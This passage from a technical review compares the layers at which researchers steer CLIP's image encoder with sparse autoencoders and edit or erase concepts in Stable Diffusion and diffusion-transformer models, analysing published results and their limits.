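Applying the projection only under certain conditions limits which images it can damage, but doesn't separate the artifact from useful features. If a zebra stands next to a hurdle and the model classifies it as a horse, both conditions are met, and the projection weakens the stripe features that could have corrected the mistake. For images that contain the artifact, the result still depends on finding a layer where the artifact's direction overlaps little with the evidence for the right class.

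## Steering CLIP's image encoder at middle and final layers

Zeroing units or projecting out a direction requires the operator to find a direction for each concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of candidate directions for a layer at once, without labels, which an operator can raise or lower while the model runs. Two studies used SAEs to steer CLIP's image encoder and favored different layers. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed unwanted cues and recommended middle layers. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, amplified whatever was distinctive in each image and got the best results at the last layer.

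Both studies used versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which had 12 layers in most experiments. CLIP compares an image with the class names using the final state of the class token.

### Training a sparse autoencoder and changing one feature

The experimenter records the activations at one layer and trains the SAE to reproduce them, leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. For each token h, which is a patch vector or the class token, the SAE computes a list of feature strengths f and rebuilds the token from them:

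f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each dⱼ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained with a loss that has one term rewarding an accurate copy of the input and another pushing most feature strengths to zero. A top-k SAE drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths. Joseph and colleagues used 49,152 features for tokens of 768 numbers each. Researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at the images that activate it most.

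To set feature j to a new strength s, the operator changes the token to

h′ = h + (s − fⱼ)dⱼ

With s = 0, the formula removes the feature. Suppose a token is h = (4.2, 2.9) and the SAE rebuilds it as (4, 3), using a "written text" feature of strength 4 along (1, 0) and another feature of strength 3 along (0, 1). Removing the text feature this way gives (0.2, 2.9). Deleting it from the SAE's reconstruction and passing on the result would instead give (0, 3), which also discards the part of the token that the SAE failed to reproduce.

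### Reconstruction error as a side effect

Chatzoudis and colleagues measured the cost of that missing part by replacing CLIP's class token with the SAE's copy, without steering anything. They used two versions of the encoder, with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, on small photographs (CIFAR-100), bird species (CUB-200) and a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Images and patch width | Accuracy without SAE | Copy at last layer | Copies at all layers |
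|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 | 61.07% | 58.22% | 58.01% |
| CIFAR-100, 16 | 63.96% | 63.42% | 64.05% |
| CUB-200, 32 | 51.76% | 48.08% | 47.45% |
| CUB-200, 16 | 55.06% | 51.43% | 51.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 32 | 56.64% | 36.33% | 30.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 16 | 61.08% | 54.84% | 52.96% |

In the worst case, copying at the last layer alone caused a 20-point drop. An experimenter who steers through the SAE's copy could easily mistake this drop for an effect of the steered concept. To avoid this, the experimenter can compare the steered model with one that runs the unaltered copy, or keep the part the copy leaves out, as the formula for h′ does.

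The error can also distort a layer sweep, because SAEs fit some layers better than others. In one set that Joseph and colleagues trained, with 64 active features per token, the SAE explained 68 percent of the variance in activations at the 3rd layer and 83 percent at the 10th. They report the same classification loss with and without the SAE at every layer, to three decimal places. But that loss, 6.762, is close to the 6.908 expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, so it was probably not sensitive enough to detect the damage.

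### Measuring how well a feature steers

Joseph and colleagues gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words and recorded the probability it assigned to each word for an image. They then set one feature to a high strength at every patch and recorded the probabilities again. A feature's steerability is the squared change in probability, summed over the words and averaged over images. If a feature moves all the probability to n words equally, its steerability is about 1/n, so a score of 1 means every image now gets the same word.

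Joseph and colleagues' "dragon" feature did this. An "apache" feature spread the probability over helicopter-related words, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". At the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features scored above 0.10, and about 100 steered perfectly. They report that 10 to 15 percent of features are typically steerable in the deeper layers.

They also compared the features with the layer's original 768 neurons. A quarter of the features (about 12,000) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and a quarter of the neurons (192) gave access to about 50. The features covered more words because there were more of them, not because each one reached more words.

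Deep layers are highly steerable, but they aren't necessarily the best place to suppress a concept. The test used a steering strength of 150, above which the results stopped changing. At the last layer, steering this strong can overwhelm the image's own features, and only a normalization and a projection follow before the output. When steering is applied in earlier layers, the remaining blocks can still transform or weaken its effect. The metric also doesn't measure whether the promoted concepts are related, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promotes two kinds of dog.

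Depth affects patch tokens and the class token differently. In the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues examined, patch tokens had 300 to 700 active features, with more at the centre of the image. The class token had few at first and gained many more around the 7th and 8th layers. In one set of SAEs, trained on the outputs of the feedforward networks, its average rose from 3 active features in the first layer to 31 in the sixth. This is consistent with the class token gathering image content gradually, so steering it early changes a vector that still has few active features.

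### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds at each layer

Joseph and colleagues tested suppression on two tasks in which CLIP relies on a misleading cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, CLIP had to classify gender, and the cue was blond hair. In the Waterbirds images, the cue was the background.

At each layer, they zeroed the features that were more active on images with the cue than on images without it, by at least a threshold τ. They chose τ on validation images in two ways. Under the strict rule, τ had to give both the best overall accuracy and the best accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of class and cue on which CLIP does worst. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritised the worst group and allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4 percent.

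They trained several SAEs per layer. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy that any of them reached on the test images, with layers counted from one (the paper starts at 0):

| Layer | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.78% | 77.78% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 1 | 79.44% | 81.67% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 2 | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.43% | 30.84% |
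| 3 | 79.44% | 82.78% | 24.61% | 24.61% |
| 4 | 78.89% | 83.33% | 24.14% | 33.96% |
| 5 | 80.00% | 80.56% | 23.21% | 27.73% |
| 6 | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.74% | 36.60% |
| 7 | 80.00% | 81.11% | 22.43% | 33.18% |
| 8 | 81.11% | 84.44% | 22.43% | 28.66% |
| 9 | 81.11% | 85.56% | 22.43% | 24.92% |
| 10 | 79.44% | 86.67% | 22.74% | 22.74% |
| 11 | 80.00% | 83.89% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 12 | 80.56% | 83.33% | 22.43% | 23.83% |

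Joseph and colleagues conclude that middle layers separate concepts best. The strongest evidence is the relaxed Waterbirds column, where accuracy peaks at the 6th layer and falls almost to the unedited level by the 10th. If the group has 642 images, which would fit all the percentages, editing at the 6th layer corrected a net 91 images, compared with 9 at the last layer.

The strict CelebA column is much weaker evidence. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 180 images. If that is the group size, steering at the best layers, the 8th and 9th, got only one more image classified correctly than steering at the last layer. The relaxed column has a clearer peak, but it is at the 10th of 12 layers, closer to the end than the middle. The strict Waterbirds results are best at the 3rd layer, where the gain is 14 images.

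The choice of SAE mattered about as much as the choice of layer. At the 10th layer, the relaxed CelebA score was 86.67 percent with one SAE and 79.44 percent with another, a wider gap than between the best and worst layers in the column. Picking the best of several SAEs by their scores on the test images also inflates the results. Most layers had five SAEs for CelebA, but the 3rd and 10th had four, which put them at a slight disadvantage.

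The controls support the claim that the chosen features represented the cues. Removing random features nearly always left accuracy unchanged or almost unchanged. This also suggests that reconstruction error did not drive the results, since imperfect reconstructions would have changed some predictions even when the removed features were harmless. Removing the original model's neurons did not improve accuracy for the worst group in Waterbirds, and in CelebA it helped less than removing SAE features.

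Joseph and colleagues suggest that it is best to remove a diffuse cue, such as a background, early, before it mixes with other features, and to remove a localized cue, such as blond hair, later. The results fit this idea, but two cues are too few to establish it. Hair and background differ in more than how widely they spread across the image, and CLIP may rely on one much more than on the other.

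### Suppressing written text

For written text, Joseph and colleagues steered only the last layer, so this test doesn't support their preference for middle layers. They selected 495 features that were more active when an image had a misleading word on it, or whose directions were similar to those of such features, and set them to zero. The comparison method, Defense-Prefix, adds a trained token before the class name and leaves the image encoder alone. The table gives accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading text:

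| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing the features lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The method beat Defense-Prefix on one of the three sets, by one point, which is weak evidence for the paper's claim of state-of-the-art performance. Still, this test is much broader than the one for the weight edit against the "iPod" label, which used six photographs.

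Text can also be suppressed earlier in the encoder. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) identified the circuits, or sets of connections between attention heads and feedforward networks, that transmit a misleading word overlaid on an image. They then weakened the word's direction in the components along those connections. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1 to 2.8 percent and accuracy on the attacked images rose from 34.7 to 50.0 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0 to 55.8 percent. Suppressing another style of text overlay lowered accuracy on clean images more, by about 7 points.

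Żukowska and colleagues also varied the deepest layer that the circuit could include. Interventions limited to early layers reduced the attack's success, while interventions on random circuits of the same size did not. Each step added layers to those already included, so the sweep shows that early layers can be enough but not how individual layers compare.

Other recent defences target components inside layers. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates and suppresses the parts of CLIP responsible for its sensitivity to text, without using gradients. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) argues against treating layers as indivisible blocks and intervenes on attention. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads in five sizes of CLIP and reports gains of up to 46.9 points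 and better results than earlier defences. So for written text, the choice of heads may matter more than the layer.

### Sharpening the class token at the last layer

Chatzoudis and colleagues had a different aim. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering, has no target concept and needs no labels. It trains a top-k SAE on the class token and, for each image, multiplies the strengths of all active features by a factor γ. It then adds λ times the resulting change to the original class token x and rescales the sum to x's length. Before rescaling, this gives

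x + α(x − b) + αε, where α = λ(γ − 1)

Here b is close to the average class token, and ε is the SAE's reconstruction minus the original. On CIFAR-100, the best settings were γ = 1.5 and λ = 2.1, so α was 1.05. The method therefore roughly doubles the difference between an image's class token and the average class token. This can help CLIP distinguish similar classes. Accuracy on tractors, which CLIP had often misclassified as lawn mowers, rose from 55 to 80 percent.

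Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 3.45 points with 32-pixel patches and by 4.12 points with 16-pixel patches. Gains on CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet were between 0.93 and 1.84 points. If the SAE were perfect, ε would be zero and the same step would need only the average class token, not the SAE. Comparing the method with that simpler step would show whether the learned features contribute anything.

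Steering becomes risky when the copy is poor, because the formula then adds a large error αε. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured the quality of the copy by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a copy no better than the average token. When they used a single SAE for three datasets, the fraction was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 1.93 on CUB-200. Accuracy still rose on CIFAR-100, but on CUB-200 it fell by 2.95 and 5.84 points for the two encoders.

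They therefore added a check that skips steering for any image the SAE reconstructs with too high an error. On photographs of aircraft, which the SAE had not been trained on, unchecked steering lowered accuracy from 24.87 to 18.57 percent. The strictest check left every image unsteered, which restored the original accuracy. But low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that steering will help. On satellite images, the same check allowed steering on 54 percent of images, and accuracy was 30.39 percent, compared with 31.61 without steering and 30.76 with unchecked steering.

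### Adding layers 11 and 10

To study depth, Chatzoudis and colleagues steered the class token at one, two or three of the last layers, using CIFAR-100 and the encoder with 16-pixel patches:

| Layers steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.96% |
| 12 | 68.08% |
| 11 and 12 | 65.72% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 59.36% |

They conclude that steering works best at the final layer. But the test adds layers to those already being steered and never steers layer 10 or 11 alone, so it doesn't show that either is a worse choice than layer 12.

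Steering at more layers also makes the overall steering stronger. If steering at each layer doubles the image's difference from the average and the skip connections carry the result forward, steering at two layers multiplies the difference by about four, and at three layers by about eight. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that steering too strongly lowers accuracy even at one layer, and they don't mention reducing the strength when they added layers. A fairer test would retune the strength for each combination of layers.

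### Why the two studies recommend different layers

One possible reason is that removing a cue such as the background requires a layer where it is still separate from the bird, while sharpening a class benefits from an almost complete representation. Sharpening benefits from this because it amplifies whatever distinguishes the image, whether or not it is relevant to the class. At the last layer, the result is also compared directly with the class names, with no later blocks to distort it.

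The studies also steered different tokens. Joseph and colleagues trained their SAEs on all tokens, while Chatzoudis and colleagues steered only the class token. Removing a background cue from the patches in a middle layer keeps later attention from carrying it to the class token. Sharpening the class token in the same layer would amplify a summary that still lacks much of the image. Because the studies differ in both aim and tokens, we can't tell from their results which difference matters more. Removing the cue from the class token alone, at each layer in turn, would help separate their effects.

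Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to disturbances that build up from layer to layer. Reconstruction error is unlikely to be the main disturbance. In the same encoder on the same images, replacing the class token with the SAE's reconstruction at every layer left accuracy at 64.05 percent, about where it started, although those SAEs used 256 active features instead of 128. Repeated amplification is a better explanation for the fall to 59.36 percent. In addition, the SAE at layer 12 was trained on unsteered tokens, so it may reconstruct tokens already steered at layer 11 less well.

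*ReSAE* (2026) proposes a way to make interventions at several layers less likely to amplify the same information twice. It predicts each chosen layer's activations from those of the previous chosen layer and trains that layer's SAE only on what the prediction misses.

The recommendations conflict less than they seem to. For blond hair under the strict setting, the last layer did almost as well as the best one, so someone who wants a single layer for both purposes could reasonably try the last layer first. For backgrounds, the last layer did much worse than the 6th, which is a strong reason to choose an earlier layer there.

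### Single-layer comparisons in 2026

No 2026 study appears to have steered CLIP at each layer separately with equal strength. The nearest comparison in an image encoder is Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which removed single features at the 6th and 11th of 12 layers in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. Li tested whether the effect of removing a feature depended on the random starting values of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Li matched each feature to the most similar one in an SAE trained from a different start, removed each separately, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

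With 6,144 features per SAE, 11.9 percent of pairs passed at layer 6 and 40.5 percent at layer 11. In most of the pairs that failed at layer 6, the two features already pointed in different directions or responded to different patches at that layer, so the later layers were not the main cause. Li developed the test on the layer 11 experiment, so that result is less independent than the one at layer 6. Halving the number of features at layer 11 raised the share that passed to 69.9 percent, so the design of the SAE matters as well as the depth.

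These results are about reproducibility, not how well steering works, but they suggest caution about suppression in middle layers, where a good result may depend on one particular SAE. A sweep should therefore average over several SAEs per layer. Other work in 2026 still chooses its layers in advance. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), for example, trains one SAE on the class token at DINOv3's final layer and another on the patches at its second-to-last layer.

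Research on language models shows what the missing sweep could look like. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) steers every layer separately and compares the layers using a steering strength scaled to the size of each layer's activations. The best layers were 35 to 52 percent of the way through three of the models, but 63 to 70 percent through a fourth, Qwen2.5. Scaling can make a large difference even between nearby layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examined one model whose activations had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The paper estimates that, with the same settings, steering was therefore about 2.5 times stronger at layer 24, where the model's output became incoherent.

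*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tests models that generate images and text, using a design that would fix the main gap in the CLIP experiment. It compares steering at a single early, middle or late layer, at a range of layers around each, and at all layers together, using the same set of strengths each time. The equivalent for CLIP would be to steer layers 10, 11 and 12 separately as well as together, with each strength set as a fraction of the length of the activation vectors at that layer.

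## Where to edit text-to-image models

A text-to-image model has no single scale of depth along which to sweep layers. In Stable Diffusion, which most of the studies below use, a 12-block text encoder gives the denoising U-Net one vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. To remove Van Gogh's style, an editor could change how the encoder represents his name, how the U-Net processes the vectors for his name, or how the U-Net renders the image.

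### Three places and many steps

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes a query from the features at each image position, and uses two weight matrices to turn each token's vector into a key and a value. Each position then receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match its query. (In the rewriting method, "key" and "value" instead mean a layer's input and output.) The U-Net's other layers, mainly convolutions and self-attention, work on image features alone.

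| Edited part | What the edit changes | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | What the name means to the U-Net | A different wording may avoid the edit |
| Cross-attention | What the U-Net takes from the name | A different wording may avoid the edit |
| Image layers | How the U-Net draws, whatever the prompt | Similar concepts may suffer |

The text encoder runs once per prompt, but the U-Net might run for 50 steps. A change to the U-Net's weights acts at every step, while an operator can steer activations at selected steps only.

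Most systems also run the U-Net twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the two noise predictions. This is called classifier-free guidance:

combined prediction = ε(no prompt) + α(ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt))

Suppose the guidance scale α is 7. An edit that shifts only the prediction with the prompt by d shifts the combined prediction by 7d, while an edit that shifts the predictions with and without the prompt by d shifts it by d. Guidance can therefore amplify a text-side edit much more than an equally large edit to the image layers, so the size of the weight change is a poor basis for comparing the two.

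### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion. For a caption such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" before the text encoder, so that the image lost the style. They then restored one layer's original activations, at every denoising step if the layer was in the U-Net. If the style returned, they counted the layer as causal. They automated this judgment with CLIP-Score, which uses a CLIP model to measure the similarity between an image and a caption. They set the score threshold using human ratings of images from ten prompts for each attribute.

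In the U-Net, causal layers were scattered among the 70 layers tested and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net was causal only for actions. The text encoder had a single causal location for all four attributes, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name.

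The encoder's design may explain this. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Gogh" is the first position where the whole name is available. The first self-attention layer is the earliest that can combine the parts of the name, and later tokens can then copy the result.

In tracing experiments, cross-attention layers mostly weren't causal, yet several successful edits change those layers. Restoring one cross-attention layer may do little because all the others still receive the corrupted prompt. As in language models, an edit to a layer may work even when tracing doesn't locate the concept there.

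The single location also didn't carry over to newer models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) reports that causal tracing failed to locate knowledge in SD-XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and in DeepFloyd. Tracing may have failed in SD-XL partly because restoring a layer in one of its two text encoders leaves the other's output corrupted.

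### A closed-form edit of the text encoder

Basu and colleagues used the location they had found for an edit called DIFF-QUICKFIX. It changes the output matrix of the first self-attention layer so that "Van Gogh" produces the output of a neutral word such as "painting". If k is the vector that reaches the matrix for "Van Gogh", v is the output for "painting" and W₀ is the original matrix, the edit minimizes

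‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

The second term keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The solution needs no training:

W = W₀ + (v − W₀k)kᵀ / (λ + kᵀk)

This is a rank-one update, like the one for GANs, but its row vector is k instead of C⁻¹k. Without the statistics in C, the update also partly applies to artists whose vectors resemble Van Gogh's. But removing Van Gogh's style didn't harm Monet's in the example images.

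The same edit was tried at each of the encoder's 12 self-attention layers and worked only at the first. There, it took under a second and lowered the CLIP-Score between the images and the removed concept about as much as fine-tuning did. Edits at the other 11 layers left the score high. A similar edit updated a fact. When the prompt asked for the president of the United States, the score for Donald Trump, who was out of office at the time, fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

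Two features of the test could distort the ranking of layers. The formula moves the output for k only a fraction kᵀk / (λ + kᵀk) of the way to v. With λ = 1, this fraction is 90 percent if kᵀk is 9 but only 20 percent if it is 0.25. A layer with short input vectors would therefore look hard to edit unless the experimenter tuned λ for it. The score also doesn't distinguish a good edit from a broken one, since an image of random noise would also have a low similarity to "Van Gogh".

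### Changing the prompt at a few layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues replaced tracing with a more direct test, LocoGen. Normally, all cross-attention layers in the U-Net receive the same prompt. LocoGen gives a few consecutive layers a different one, such as "a dog", while the others receive "a dog in the style of Van Gogh". The experimenter repeats this at different positions in the network and looks for the one where the style disappears.

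LocoGen finds the layers that a concept needs to appear, whereas tracing looks for a layer that can restore the concept by itself. If a style appears only when several layers receive the name associated with it, LocoGen can find those layers even though restoring any one of them would not bring the style back. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report that a small fraction of the cross-attention layers controlled style, objects or facts.

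Their editing method, LocoEdit, then changes the key and value matrices in those layers with a closed-form update. The results differed by model:

| Model | Causal tracing | LocoEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Early Stable Diffusion | First layer of the text encoder | Worked |
| SD-XL | No clear location | Worked |
| DeepFloyd | No clear location | Failed |

DeepFloyd uses a T5 text encoder, in which every token can attend to every other, so the vectors for "dog" and "style" may also contain information about Van Gogh. An edit aimed at his name would miss that information. LocoGen wouldn't have this problem, because it replaces the whole prompt.

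In a human study, raters confirmed LocoGen's effect in 92.58 percent of cases, but this counts every rating above 1 on a five-point scale, including slight changes, so it is weaker evidence for the located layers than it first appears. The paper is also inconsistent about how many neighbouring layers it used for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL, so anyone repeating the work on those models would need to try several values.

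### Protecting other artists

Unified Concept Editing, another closed-form method for cross-attention, protects chosen concepts explicitly. As *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) sets out, it minimizes

Σ ‖Wc − v‖² over the concepts to erase + Σ ‖Wc − W₀c‖² over the concepts to keep

where c is a concept's text vector and v is the output that should replace the erased concept's.

An invented case with two artists shows the effect. The vector of the artist to erase is (1, 0), that of the artist to keep is (0.8, 0.6), and a term with λ = 0.1 again holds the weights close to W₀. The table gives the share of the intended change that each artist receives:

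| Objective | Erased artist | Kept artist |
|---|---|---|
| Erases one artist, protects nobody | 91% | 73% |
| Also protects the other artist | 81% | 14% |

Protecting concepts greatly reduces the side effect but slightly weakens the erasure. The kept concepts serve the same purpose as C in the GAN rewrite, but the editor has to list them. An artist missing from the list is protected only if that artist's vector resembles those of listed artists.

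### Concept ablation by fine-tuning

Two studies from March 2023 compared groups of weights by fine-tuning them. They used early versions of Stable Diffusion and are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use their methods as baselines.

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) trained the model to treat a target concept as a broader one, the anchor. To remove Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, they trained the model's noise prediction for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" to match its own prediction for "a cute little cat". They also trained it on ordinary cat images to preserve the anchor. Training took about five minutes per concept.

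They compared three choices of weights. One of these, training only the key and value matrices, came from earlier work on teaching models new concepts. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) had analysed how much different types of weights changed during full fine-tuning, then trained only a small subset of the weights in cross-attention.

| Weights trained | Main result |
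|---|---|
| Text embedding of the concept | Removed it quickly, but misspelled prompts could bring it back |
| Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Removed it quickly and withstood small misspellings, but did slightly more harm to related concepts |
| All U-Net weights | Worked best for memorized images |

The first two results are averages over four targets, published as curves. They show a trade-off between specificity and generalization on the text side. A misspelled name probably splits into different tokens, whose embeddings training did not change, and the encoder may still recognize the intended person. Cross-attention comes after the encoder, so an edit there can also affect misspelled names.

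Memorized images are near-copies of training pictures that the model produces for certain prompts. Kumari and colleagues trained all the U-Net weights to remove them, and the share of generated images that were close copies fell from 60.1 percent to 0.3 percent, averaged over eight cases. They report that training all the weights worked best but give no rates for the other choices of weights, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

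Removing a name doesn't stop every prompt from producing the concept. After Van Gogh was ablated, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, and that title had to be ablated separately.

### Erasure inside and outside cross-attention

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained the model to move away from a concept instead of towards an anchor. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise with the concept's name, ε(c), and without a prompt, ε(no prompt). When the edited model receives the name, training makes it predict

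ε(no prompt) − η(ε(c) − ε(no prompt))

If a model predicts 3 for one number in the image with the name and 2 without it, and η is 1, the new target is 1, so the name now lowers the prediction by 1 instead of raising it by 1.

They trained either the cross-attention weights (ESD-x) or all the other U-Net weights (ESD-u), and recommended a different choice for each of two purposes:

- **Named styles.** ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and barely affected other artists. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in the style of other artists.
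- **Content to remove under any prompt.** For nudity, ESD-u worked best. Their test had 4,703 prompts, many of which don't mention nudity. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, so a method that reacts only to explicit words would miss many of them.

One comparison used two similar images of cars, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". In the layers examined, self-attention contributed to the car's features in both images, while cross-attention's contribution depended on the word. Training the image layers therefore generalizes better to prompts that don't name the concept, but it is less specific when related concepts share visual features.

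Later studies partly support this rule. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) also found that training the layers outside cross-attention removed nudity better. But *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that training only cross-attention with a different objective reduced nudity significantly more than ESD-x. So some of ESD-x's weakness came from its objective, and its failure on nudity doesn't rule out editing cross-attention.

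Training more of the network risks more damage. In *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), training the whole U-Net tended to ruin image generation after fewer training steps than training cross-attention alone. When comparing results, it helps to check what each paper trained, because *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as training all parameters, although the original ESD-u did not train cross-attention.

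That paper also describes AdvUn, an erasure method whose developers tried different layers of the text encoder and the U-Net. Erasing in the text encoder gave the best resistance to adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring back an erased concept. Kumari and colleagues trained only the embedding of the concept's own words, whereas changing the encoder's weights can also affect many other wordings. This difference may explain why their misspelling result seems to conflict with AdvUn's.

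Cross-attention remains the usual place to edit. The comparison methods in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) include ESD-x, concept ablation and Unified Concept Editing, which all change cross-attention weights in that study. Receler, a method covered in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), instead leaves these weights unchanged and adds small trainable layers after each cross-attention layer.

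Some newer methods also select among the cross-attention layers. *Editing Pre-trained Vision Models for Multi-granularity Adaptation* uses a greedy search to find the layers that matter for a concept. It then erases the concept only in parts of the image whose features resemble it, to protect similar concepts elsewhere.

### Layers in diffusion transformers

Many newer text-to-image models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of blocks that process the image as a sequence of patches. Depth in the denoising network is easier to describe in these models because the blocks follow one another without the U-Net's downsampling and upsampling. However, the models differ in how they take in the text. PixArt-α has separate cross-attention layers, while in FLUX the text and image tokens share the same attention layers, so a rule such as "train only cross-attention" has no exact equivalent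 in FLUX.

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) searches for the blocks that matter most for a given concept in FLUX, PixArt-α and SANA. To check a location, it withholds information about the concept from the selected blocks and generates the image again. It then fine-tunes only these blocks to remove the concept or teach the model a new one.

The important blocks were distributed differently in each model, so a block number that works in PixArt-α won't necessarily work in FLUX. Withholding information from the selected blocks shows that the model needs them to draw the concept, but doesn't show that they are the best ones to train.

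The closest evidence on steering comes from *Inject Where It Matters*, whose method selected different layers for preserving the original image and for following the prompt. It therefore seems unlikely that one block is best for all kinds of steering, but no study appears to have settled this by steering each block of a diffusion transformer separately at equal strength.

### Location information in an image editor

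Programs that edit photographs from written instructions can have another set of layers to choose from. In Qwen-Image-Edit, a 28-layer vision-language model reads the photograph and the instruction, and its last layer's activations guide a diffusion transformer. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (Baron, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this editor often changes the wrong object in crowded scenes.

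They wrote instructions for 200 such scenes, for example to recolour the third scooter from the left. When asked to write out the target's coordinates, the vision-language model was correct in 89.0 percent of cases. The complete editor changed the right object and nothing else in 57.5 percent.

To find out where the location was available, they trained small networks to predict a box around the target from the activations of different layers. The results, with layers counted from one, were:

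| Layers | How well the small network learned the location |
|---|---|
| 1st to 14th | Poorly |
| 16th to 25th | Fastest, when it read only the tokens of the instruction |
| 26th and 27th | Poorly |
| 28th, the one the editor uses | Slowly |

Location information was clearer in earlier layers than in the last one, but only as far back as the middle of the network. The most informative layer also varied with the instruction, so using a fixed middle layer instead of the last one might help some edits and not others.

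Baron and colleagues used the middle layers to predict a box and drew it on the photograph. They then fine-tuned the diffusion transformer to edit inside the box and remove the box afterwards. Their method had the best average score for following instructions among those they compared, and it changed the background little. A version that averaged the activations of all layers scored lower.

The improvement shows that better location information helps, but they passed it on as a drawn box and didn't test feeding the middle layers' activations directly to the diffusion transformer. Steering those layers in the existing editor might not help, because the later layers could undo the change before it reaches the activations that the diffusion transformer reads.
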